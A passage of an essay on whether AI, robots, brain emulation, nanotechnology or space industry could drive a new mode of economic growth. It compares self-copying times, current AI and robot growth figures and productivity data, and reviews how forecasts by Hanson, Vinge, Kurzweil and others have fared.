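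Davidson and Hadshar reach doubling times of a few hours by extending this trend to the largest number of robots that Earth could power. They start from fewer than 100,000 humanoids and end with 100 trillion, which allows 30 doublings' worth of learning. But mines, steelworks and power stations already exist on a huge scale. The energy limit in their calculation is about 500 times what people use now. If energy use grew in step with industry as a whole, industry could double only nine more times before reaching that limit, and its doubling time would fall from a year to about six and a half weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that equipment with a slower learning rate could hold back the rest.

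The energy supply might be able to grow fast enough. In the fourth part of his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long a power system needs to produce the energy that went into building it. He designs solar panels as thin plastic films that last only a year, because panels built for 25 years would waste material in an economy that doubles so quickly. A system of these panels, including batteries, power lines and the factories to make them, could double in ten days to a month. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could well take longer to copy than the power supply.

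Living things are the most direct evidence that self-copying can be fast. Under good conditions, a rat population can double in about six weeks and fruit flies can double in days. Davidson and Hadshar prefer these examples to bacteria because animals have brains, so they might be a better model for machines that follow complicated instructions. Duckweed, a floating plant, doubles its mass in under two days, and one species of bacterium reportedly takes less than ten minutes, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. These examples show that no general law prevents doubling in weeks. But rats eat food that other organisms made, and none of these species can turn ore into steel or make a computer chip.

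### Successive stages and real rivals

The table compares the copying times that advocates have claimed for each kind of equipment with Hanson's forecast for the whole economy.

| Equipment | Claimed time to copy or repay itself | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Software worker | Almost no time to copy the program, and about a week for its computer to earn back its price (*The AI Industrial Explosion*) | Chip plants and power stations |
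| Humanoid robot | 6 weeks (Binder) to 5 months (Davidson and Hadshar) | New factories and the industries that supply them |
| Robot factories | About 1 year (Davidson and Hadshar) | Shortages of particular parts |
| Whole industrial supply chain | 9 to 14 months, or 4 to 8 with redesigned production (Binder) | The years needed to change over from today's economy |
| Miniature machine shop | 5 weeks | Building full-size goods |
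| Lunar factory | 90 days (O'Neill) to about 1 year (Freitas and Gilbreath) | Parts from Earth, in O'Neill's plan |
| Nanofactory | 1 hour (Freitas and Merkle) to 10 hours (Freitas) | A complete design, raw materials and cooling |
| **Hanson's forecast for the economy** | **1.3 to 2.3 weeks, or a week to a month in his 2008 essay** | |

Most of the times for robots and computers that beat or approach Hanson's forecast are payback times for a single machine. A short payback time means that investors would want more of these machines, but it doesn't measure how fast the economy could supply them. Nanofactories are the only equipment in the table that could in theory copy themselves much faster than the forecast requires, and they are the furthest from existing.

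If Davidson and Hadshar are right about the order, most of the candidates aren't rivals. Machine intelligence would make robot factories possible, and these could shorten the doubling time from 15 years to about one, which is roughly the growth mode Hall predicted. Reaching Hanson's doubling time of a few weeks would take a second speed-up of similar size, which could come from years of learning, smaller machines or nanotechnology. Historians might then see two new growth modes or a single long acceleration. In either case, machine intelligence would drive the first speed-up, and nanotechnology could drive the second.

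Space industry would come late in this sequence, since a lunar factory would copy itself no faster than a good one on Earth. If industry doubled every year, its waste heat would become a serious problem in about ten years, giving it a reason to leave Earth.

Designed software and brain emulation remain rivals because either could supply the minds that run the factories, and whichever came second would arrive in an economy already growing fast. Emulation would be at a disadvantage because it needs more computing. At the prices used to calculate Binder's one-week payback, the hardware for a level 4 emulation would take about 19 years to earn back its cost.

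Hanson argues that if an intelligence explosion requires machines at least as smart as people, factories will be making substitutes for workers before it can begin. Davidson and Hadshar instead expect AI to speed up its own development while people still do the physical work. AI does a growing share of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, while robots still do little of the world's manual labour, which fits Davidson and Hadshar's order better. The later stages they predict are less certain, and they allow that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology quickly enough to skip much of the robot stage.

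## Whether any candidate is already growing at the new rate

If machine intelligence will drive the next growth mode, some part of it should already be growing about as fast as the whole economy eventually will. Hanson suggested this test in the May 2000 version of his paper on growth modes. In his model, a new mode begins as a small sector of the old economy and grows at its own fast rate from the start. Total output hardly changes until that sector is large, so the new mode can be spotted earlier by looking at fast-growing sectors than by looking at the total.

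### Scientific journals in 1750

Hanson's example is science, where the number of journals doubled about every 15 years from around 1750, when world product took about a century to double. By 1900 there were roughly a thousand times as many journals, and the world economy was speeding up towards the 15-year doubling time that Hanson observed in the late twentieth century. Farming seems to fit as well, since populations that lived on domesticated plants and animals grew exponentially for several thousand years before farming overtook hunting.

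Simple arithmetic shows why the total moves so late. If a new sector makes up a share s of output, the whole economy grows at

g = s × (growth of the new sector) + (1 − s) × (growth of everything else)

Suppose a sector is 0.1% of output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. In its first year it adds about 0.1 percentage points to growth, too little to notice in the statistics. Seven years later it makes up about 9% of output and adds about nine points. Normal economic growth today therefore doesn't rule out a new growth mode, and the statistics would give only a few years' warning of one.

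At best, the test gives the new growth rate to within a factor of two or three. The number of journals doubled only every 30 years from about 1650 to 1750, so an observer in 1740 would have predicted a new mode half as fast as the one that came. The estimate also depends on what one counts. The number of "important" discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers every 10. Hanson's fitted doubling time for the completed industrial mode, 6.3 years, is shorter than any of these, and he suggests that only a very broad measure of scientific activity would match it. He also chose his example knowing how the industrial transition turned out.

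### Chips, agents and revenue

In 2000, Hanson found it "at least suggestive" that computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from about sixfold growth in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

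The capacity to run AI agents is closer to a count of machine workers than raw computing capacity is. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. By this measure, the same amount of raw computing could do roughly three quarters more agent work than a year earlier.

But a sector's weight in the economy depends on spending, and part of the growth in computing comes from falling prices. Davidson and Hadshar put the doubling time of computing power per dollar at about two years. If that holds for AI chips, a 2.5-fold annual rise in computing requires only about a 1.8-fold annual rise in spending, so spending would double about every 15 months. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the combined capital spending of five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at roughly $97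 billion in 2020. Their spending passed $400 billion in 2025, and projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that such totals include spending unrelated to AI.

Revenue shows whether customers value what the chips produce. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that the companies developing AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable share of the US software industry's output. Most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so sales have a lot of room to grow.

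One measure is already growing as fast as Hanson forecast for the whole economy. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about once a month, with that use valued at the prices customers pay. But no research budget could grow that fast for long, and doubling times of weeks are common in things that have only just started.

The longer-running AI series double every five months to two and a half years. If one of them is the start of a new growth mode, that mode looks more like Hall's forecast of doubling every year than Hanson's forecast of doubling every few weeks. The same was true when Hanson proposed the test, since the hardware he pointed to was doubling dozens of times more slowly than the economy he predicted.

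### Robots

Physical production is growing much more slowly. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, the number of robots doubles every eight years. It is growing faster than the world economy, but slower than the 12% a year that Hanson expects of ordinary industry once its transition is complete.

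The International Federation of Robotics forecasts 655,000 new robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 7% a year, so it doesn't expect a jump soon. Demand is growing faster outside factories, where companies use robots for jobs such as moving goods. Shipments of these professional service robots rose 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000, though the federation counted growth of only 9% the year before.

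Totals like these could hide the kind of small, fast-growing sector the test is meant to find. Humanoid robots are the obvious sector to check. Denain and Rivière's figures imply that manufacturers made about 17,000 in 2025 and could be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. Output would then double every eight or nine months, about the same pace as AI chips. But the 2030 figure is an estimate of what manufacturers could make if demand surged, and there is no long sales record yet to compare it with.

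### Brain maps, nanotechnology and space

For brain emulation, the nearest thing to a growth series is the size of the largest complete wiring diagram, which grew from the worm's 300 neurons in 1986 to the fruit fly's 166,000 in 2025. That is about nine doublings in 39 years, or one every four years or so. At that rate, researchers would finish mapping a human brain early in the next century. But it is hard to estimate the current pace from only two points, and most of the growth came in the last few years.

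The cost of mapping a neuron may be about to fall faster. The figures in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* imply that it has halved about every five years since 1986. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* projects that it will reach around $1 by 2030. To get there from about $100 today, it would have to halve every nine months. If it does, mapping will begin to look like a fast-growing sector, but a map is only one part of what an emulation needs, and no emulation does paid work yet.

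Molecular nanotechnology has no production figures because nobody yet sells goods made this way. The test therefore doesn't support nanotechnology as the next driver, but it doesn't rule it out either, because a nanofactory that copied itself in hours could grow into a large industry between two annual surveys.

Space industry that grows by using materials found in space still produces almost nothing. Rocket launches are easy to count, but they measure how fast industry on Earth can supply space.

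| Candidate | What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence | Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| | Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold | 5½ months |
| | Capital spending of five large companies, 2020–2025 | 33% | 2½ years |
| Robots, for the physical work | Industrial robots in use | 9% | 8 years |
| | Professional service robots shipped, 2025 | 24% | 3 years |
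| Brain emulation | Neurons in the largest complete map, 1986–2025 | 18% | 4 years |
| Molecular nanotechnology | No production to measure | | |
| Space industry | Almost no production from materials found in space | | |

Designed software clearly leads in this table, but some of the evidence for it also supports other candidates. Emulations would run on computers too, so in 2000 the growth of hardware was as good a sign for them as for designed software. Hall could also count that growth as evidence for nanotechnology, because he expects physical production to catch up with the growth rate of information technology. In 2026, the growth in revenue and agent use favours designed software specifically, because customers are paying for the work of trained neural networks and not just for chips that could one day run something else.

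### Why most fast sectors slow down

The test's main weakness, as Hanson recognized, is that the economy's size eventually slows almost every fast-growing sector, including scientific publishing. Pendlebury writes in *Science's Go-Go Growth* that Derek de Solla Price, the historian of science whose book supplied the journal figures, knew such growth couldn't last. In a 1998 mailing list exchange about Price's book, Hanson and a correspondent discussed a recent slowdown that one of them attributed to universities reaching the limits of their budgets. By then, however, science had kept up its pace for more than two centuries and the economy had accelerated to match it.

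AI will reach the same limit much sooner. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2½% of GDP. If that spending doubled every 15 months, it would equal the whole of today's GDP in less than seven years, after a little over five doublings. Well before then, either the spending would have to grow more slowly or the economy would have to grow faster.

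Even very optimistic investors seem to expect a slowdown. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that planned construction will cost about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, averaging 3.6% of US GDP a year. That is a larger share of the economy than Americans spent on canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications during those booms. But if spending doubled every year from its 2026 level, the total would pass $10.3 trillion before the end of 2029. The earlier booms aren't encouraging for a new growth mode either, because none of them produced one.

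Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies' capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time in 2026, so they increasingly depend on leases, loans and outside investors. Borrowing is normal for a young industry with good prospects, but a sector can grow on other people's savings only until it has absorbed most of them. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) suggests that the investment may not pay off unless productivity nearly triples.

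### What the boom has done to output

By the third quarter of 2026, US spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment was above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate that this extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, assuming that three quarters of it went on imports, which don't count towards US output. Adding the effect of higher share prices, which make people feel richer and spend more, brought the total to about 0.6%.

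Imports matter less for world product, since a chip made in Taiwan adds as much to it as one made in Arizona. But the American economy is only about a quarter of the world's, so even the full 1.3% is about a third of one per cent of world product.

The simulation covers only the effect of spending. Furman points out that the economy was already near full employment, so higher interest rates would offset some of the extra demand. The simulation also leaves out what the data centres enable people to produce, which is what would matter for a new mode. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

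His figures suggest that AI has been taking resources from other kinds of investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on new factories fell by 22% in a year, after adjusting for construction costs. Interest rates and AI may not be the only causes. Still, American companies are building fewer factories, and an economy preparing to copy its equipment every year would need many more.

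### What productivity figures can and can't detect

Output per hour in American business rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary widely, and the increase over the year to that quarter was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to Jones's figure of 2% a year for the long-run growth of the US economy.

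A stricter measure of productivity is how much people produce with the same workers and equipment, adjusted for how hard employers are using them. By the San Francisco Federal Reserve's estimate, this rose by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5% (CSIS, *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*). Carollo and colleagues also conclude that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small and that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI spread.

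Some economists read the data more hopefully. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that the US is entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, in which companies spend years adapting to a new technology before the benefits appear. aleximas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, also saw signs of AI in revised figures published by March 2026. The J-curve is a reasonable account of how earlier general-purpose technologies spread, but for at least the first few years, it fits weak productivity as well as strong productivity.

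The stricter measure, which allows for equipment, could also miss a new mode that came only from adding machine workers, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. Statisticians would probably count those workers as equipment. Output per hour of human work would still rise sharply, and 2.1% is not a sharp rise. The 0.07% figure is better evidence against the other half of the case, that AI is already speeding up new ideas across the economy.

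Workers' share of output fell to 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). This is not clear evidence that machines are replacing people, because by Jones and Tonetti's figures the share was already falling long before machines could do much office work.

### How to tell a boom from a new mode

The best time to check whether AI has started a new growth mode will be after spending on data centres stops rising as a share of GDP. In Furman's simulation, if that spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, output would be about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028 and gain little more after that. In a new growth mode, total output would keep growing faster after the share levelled off, because AI would be making the rest of the economy grow and spending on AI would grow with it.

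To show that AI had started a new growth mode, world growth would have to stay well above 3% for several years, not just a few quarters, and output per hour would have to rise outside the companies that build and sell AI. A stock market crash wouldn't rule out a new mode, since investors can overpay for a technology that later transforms the economy. If companies recovered from the crash and resumed doubling their use of AI agents every year, paying for it with what the agents earned, that would be better evidence of a new mode than any amount of growth funded by debt.

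For the whole economy to double every year, growth in robots, power stations and factories would also have to speed up until they doubled about that often. At present only chips come close. If the federation's forecast for industrial robots is right, most of the physical economy will still be growing at industrial-era speeds in 2029. Sales of humanoid robots could prove the forecast wrong, and a change may show up first in those yearly sales because they are starting from such small numbers.

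## How expectations moved from the 1990s to deep learning

When Hanson began writing about growth modes, designed software was not the clear favourite to start the next one. Many of the people he argued with in the 1990s expected molecular nanotechnology and superhuman machines to arrive almost together. Hanson doubted both, and thought brain emulation would be ready long before anyone could write a program to match a person. Opinion moved towards designed software only when neural networks began to do things that programmers had failed to code by hand.

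### When nanotechnology and AI came as a pair

In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. He called this the singularity. It became a favourite subject on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped that technology would free people from ageing, scarcity and other limits.

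Many of them treated AI and nanotechnology almost as one forecast, because a superintelligence could design molecular machines, and these could build the enormous computers that a superintelligence might need. Nick Bostrom, replying to Vinge in 1998, thought that whichever came first would fairly soon lead to the other. But he expected nanotechnology alone to work more slowly, because people would need years to design most of the products.

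Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, held the strongest version of this view. He predicted that a machine about five times as intelligent as a person would very quickly develop nanotechnology, and then reach billions of times human intelligence. In *Singularity*, a message to the list, Hanson (1998) asked what "times human intelligence" meant, since computers were already that much faster than people at arithmetic. He suggested measuring intelligence by the income it could earn. He also asked why, if so many experts agreed with Yudkowsky, he could find no published analysis supporting the prediction of explosive growth.

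The closest thing to an argument that Hanson could find was about hardware, and he answered it in a second message the same day. Computer speeds were doubling every two years, so Yudkowsky expected computers to match the human brain around 2035. If computers then took over designing faster computers, their first doubling would take two years. They would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months, and their speed would become infinite after four years.

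Hanson objected that doubling times in computer hardware had never shortened in proportion to the number of people working on it, and he didn't think that doubling the number of designers next year would double the pace of chip design. Thorstad later made much the same point against Bostrom, with better data.

Hanson was also skeptical of claims that nanotechnology would make goods almost free. Lyle Burkhead, another member of the list, argued that molecular factories would still need elaborate buildings, people with rare skills, and investors who expected to be repaid. In *The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, Hanson (1996) called this the simplest scenario to expect and said that anyone who expected something else had to explain why. Max More, a leading Extropian, expected a "surge" instead of a singularity, because even a superintelligence would have to work with slower people and organizations.

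### Forecasts from the price of computing

Other forecasters estimated the brain's computing power and predicted when an affordable computer would match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec put it at about 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil at about 2 × 10¹⁶. Each expected a desktop computer costing about $1,000 to reach his own estimate by around the mid-2020s.

Erdil and Besiroglu's price of computing allows a rough check of both forecasts, although their operations may not be quite the same as Moravec's or Kurzweil's. At $15,000 for 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough computing to match Moravec's estimate of the brain cost $1,500 in 2023. If prices kept halving every two and a half years, it reached $1,000 around 2025, so Moravec was about right. Enough to match Kurzweil's estimate cost $300,000 in 2023 and, at that rate, won't fall to $1,000 until the 2040s. Most of the difference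 comes from their estimates of the brain rather than their expectations of computers.

The sides disagreed more deeply about software than about hardware. Bostrom guessed in 1998 that once the hardware was good enough, methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms would succeed fairly quickly, perhaps within a few years. Hanson expected the software to take far longer. Bostrom's guess has held up better, though the best networks run in data centres rather than on desktop computers.

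Kurzweil also expected better technology to speed up the economy, and argued that the United States could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares that rate with US growth from 2002 to 2024, which was usually slower.

### Hanson's changing odds

In the 2004 essay that Finney circulated, Hanson wrote that software able to do almost everything people do could be centuries away at the pace of progress then. He thought brain emulation would probably succeed within about half a century. He expected the next growth mode within about seventy years based on the history of growth, since earlier modes had lasted between seven and sixteen doublings and the industrial mode had already been through more than nine.

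Hanson later estimated how many centuries this would take by asking AI researchers he met how far their own subfields had come in twenty years. A typical answer was 5% to 10% of the way to human ability, which implies 200 to 400 years for the whole distance at a steady pace. He used this estimate in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, on Overcoming Bias, to defend his book. Recent demonstrations of AI didn't change his mind, because he remembered earlier ones that had seemed just as impressive at the time.

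In the post, Hanson also considers how long an em era could last before designed AI caught up. If designed AI is 300 years away at today's pace, or 20 doublings of the economy, and ems arrive halfway, then ten doublings remain. An economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. Hanson thought it might take twenty doublings, because half of the growth in an em economy could come from making more ems instead of from new ideas. So even on his figures, designed AI might follow ems by less than two years, though fast ems would experience the wait as many centuries. A reader has since commented that the post "has aged badly".

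In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expected his analysis to be useful in at least 5% of future situations, or at least 30% if his main assumptions held. In a post on Overcoming Bias on 9 July 2019, he raised the 5% estimate to 80% and offered to bet on it at even odds.

The jump is less dramatic than it looks, because "at least 5%" was a minimum and the new figure measures something slightly different. The new figure is the chance that ems will, for a time, earn more than some share of world income, and that the book will be a useful guide to that period. This has to happen within some number of economic doublings after an em becomes as cheap as a typical worker. Hanson didn't specify the share or the number of doublings.

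Hanson became more confident by thinking about how technologies compete, not because of any new result in neuroscience. Old technologies last longest when people use them in many different situations, which is why people still walk although they have cars. He thought the same would apply to mental work because it is so varied. One reader replied on Overcoming Bias that Hanson was worrying about a lone inventor with a sudden breakthrough, when brain emulations had to beat ordinary progress in machine intelligence and would probably arrive too late.

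Two months after the post, Hanson said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. He thought the AI boom at the time looked like those of the 1930s, the 1960s and the 1990s. He accepted that AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human Go players, was an unusually large step, but thought computer science had produced steps of that size before.

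Hanson's later statements leave more room for designed software. In a post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he calls AI the most likely cause of the next growth mode, perhaps as brain emulations or "in more alien forms". The topics listed for his interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution include full human-level AI within 60 to 90 years, which is much sooner than several centuries. But he was still lecturing about brain emulations in 2026, in *The Age of EM*.

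### Bets on which comes first

Hanson has twice bet on emulation over designed software. His bet with Joshua Fox is at even odds, for whatever $3,000 in a stock market fund has grown into by the time they settle it. They will settle it when artificial minds of at least human level first control more computing power than people do, counting human brains as part of people's share. Hanson wins if most of the artificial minds' computing power belongs to minds closer to a copy of a particular brain than to the general algorithms in AI journals. He reasons that complex systems such as cities, languages and legal codes are much easier to adapt than to rebuild from scratch.

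Language models complicate this reasoning because they learn from human writing, and so pick up much of the detail that Hanson expected only a copied brain to preserve. But they don't reproduce the connections in anyone's brain, so Fox would win if they reached human level.

The other bet is with Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has worked at Epoch AI. It will be settled when fewer than 10% of American adults have a job or are looking for one. Hanson wins if emulations then contribute more to GDP than designed AI. By autumn 2024, 71 people had answered Barnett's question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on the forecasting site Metaculus. Together they gave Hanson a 3% chance.

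Neither side is likely to collect on the bet soon. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports that economists expect 55% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050, even if AI improves extremely quickly by 2030. Hanson could also win the bet and still be wrong about which technology starts the new growth mode, because designed software might start it and brain emulations might overtake that software later, before labour force participation fell to 10%.

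Forecasters on Metaculus gave Hanson a 1% chance of winning his bet that OpenAI's GPT models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, and OpenAI's sales passed that figure in time. They gave the economist Bryan Caplan an 88% chance of winning a bet that world economic output won't rise 30% above its previous peak in any single year before 2043. The forecasters were therefore almost sure that designed software would beat emulation, but saw only about a 12% chance of explosive growth before 2043.

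### What researchers expected

Few surveys have asked researchers how they expect human-level AI to come about. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups which approaches might contribute most, and let them choose more than one. About 40% of those who replied chose neural networks, one of several popular choices, and 29% chose whole brain emulation, Hanson's favourite. Nearly half of the respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence chose emulation, but none of those from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers did.

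The typical respondent gave an even chance of human-level AI by the 2040s. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016) reports the blogger Scott Alexander's complaint that Hanson rejected this survey, which used validated methods, in favour of informal ones that better suited his argument. Hanson told AI Impacts that people are overconfident about abstract, distant events. Researchers often say that computers will be able to do almost everything in 40 or 50 years, but they give answers about twice as long when asked when most people will lose their jobs. This difference is a good reason to distrust surveys, including Hanson's own. By 2026, when Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, a few decades looked like a much better estimate than two to four centuries.

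In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three quarters of the researchers who responded still thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce general human-level AI. Their doubts were about current methods of designing AI software, so they don't make brain emulation any more likely.

Answers also depend on what the AI must be able to do. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*, superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. But they gave only a 13% chance that, by 2070, AI could cheaply replace all human labour or change the world as profoundly. To drive a new growth mode, AI would have to meet something like this second standard.

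Economists seem to disagree more about what AI will do to the economy than about how capable it will become. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, differences over AI's capabilities explained only about 5% of the variation in their forecasts. They gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14% chance. Even with such progress, they expected US growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution.

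### Why opinion moved

Hanson expected designed AI to take centuries mainly because software is so hard to write. Training a neural network avoids most of that work. Developers found that larger networks trained on more data kept getting better at many tasks, with fairly small changes in method. Cheaper computing could therefore lead to new abilities as well as faster programs.

Barnett changed his mind quickly. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), he and Besiroglu responded to a warning that AI might well become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They thought the warning was strongly overstated and offered to bet against it. Barnett conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

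*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a discussion in which Barnett, the optimist, expected GDP growth to pass 5% between about 2035 and 2040, because AI had advanced quickly in games, language and mathematics as developers used more computing power. A more cautious speaker predicted 2055 to 2060, because AI still struggled with common sense and physical work.

Good results attracted money, which paid for larger networks that produced more results. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that by June 2026 the AI boom had doubled the share of US GDP spent on computing infrastructure. Brain emulation has received nothing comparable. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers whether investing $100 million in emulation would be worthwhile. In 2026, the five technology companies whose capital spending Van Nieuwerburgh studied were on course to spend that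 much in a little over an hour.

The essay argues that the money would probably be better spent elsewhere, because emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work. The investment would be worthwhile mainly if emulation could make AI much safer and a worldwide moratorium on AI gave emulation time to mature. But the two technologies are hard to compare, because nobody knows how far brain mapping would have come with even a hundredth of AI's budget.

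The other candidates advanced more slowly than their advocates had hoped. In 2007, more than 50 people from six continents helped write the eight scenarios in the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Nanotechnology Tomorrows*. Their only instruction was to assume that nanofactories would arrive by 2022. The Center said the scenarios weren't predictions, but it called the 15-year timeline "arguably optimistic" and "by no means outrageous". In 2026, Cowie and colleagues were placing carbon atoms on a chip two at a time. Nobody had emulated a worm by then either, and O'Neill's first space colony, due in 1988, had not been built.

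### How much doubt past errors justify

| Forecast | What it implied | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | AI still couldn't do most jobs |
| Moravec, 1998 | Enough cheap computing to match a brain in the 2020s | About right, on his estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | The same by about 2025 | Nearly 20 years too early, on his estimate of the brain |
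| Hanson, 1998 | World output doubling every one or two years from about 2025 | Growth of about 3% a year |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2007 | Nanofactories by 2022 (an assumption) | None |
| Hanson's bet on GPT models | Less than $1 billion in revenue before 2025 | Far more |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | No very rapid progress in AI | Both conceded in 2023 |

Forecasters expected nanofactories and faster economic growth too soon, while the people who recently bet against AI underestimated it. Anyone who assumed that technology always takes longer than expected would have taken the wrong side of both bets. Past errors are therefore a better reason to doubt that AI will soon transform the economy than to doubt that it will keep improving.

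Alexander Chislenko, who also replied to Vinge in 1998, wrote that people had been excited in turn by the growth of population, energy use, space travel and computing, each time seeing all of history as leading up to the latest trend and forgetting the one before. He suggested that people naturally pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because that is when its growth is most impressive. The current enthusiasm for AI could fit this pattern, and forecasters who share that enthusiasm would find it hard to tell whether it does.

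Nuclear power, space colonies and nanotechnology all had enthusiasts who expected them to transform the world, but none has raised the growth rate of the world economy. A standard rule for such short records is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This gives a crude estimate of one success in five, or a 20% chance that the next favourite will succeed. Counting ten failed favourites instead of three would give 8%. Today's AI deserves better odds because customers already pay for a wide range of its work, whereas nobody has ever sold a nanofactory or a space colony. But anyone who is nearly certain that AI will start a new growth mode needs strong evidence to move so far from the starting figure.

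This record gives much less reason to doubt that designed software will come before emulation. Emulation's advocates were also too pessimistic about designed software, its main rival, which by Schons's estimate would have to stall for at least two decades to lose its lead. It could stall, as the researchers who doubt current methods suggest, but that would delay a new growth mode without necessarily making emulation the technology that starts it.

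The predicted dates for faster growth are the most doubtful part of these forecasts. Hanson and Kurzweil both expected better computers to have sped up the economy by now. Computers improved enormously, but growth stayed about the same. Forecasters who expect explosive growth in the 2030s can point to much more capable technology, but they still have to explain why it will affect output so much sooner than earlier computers did.
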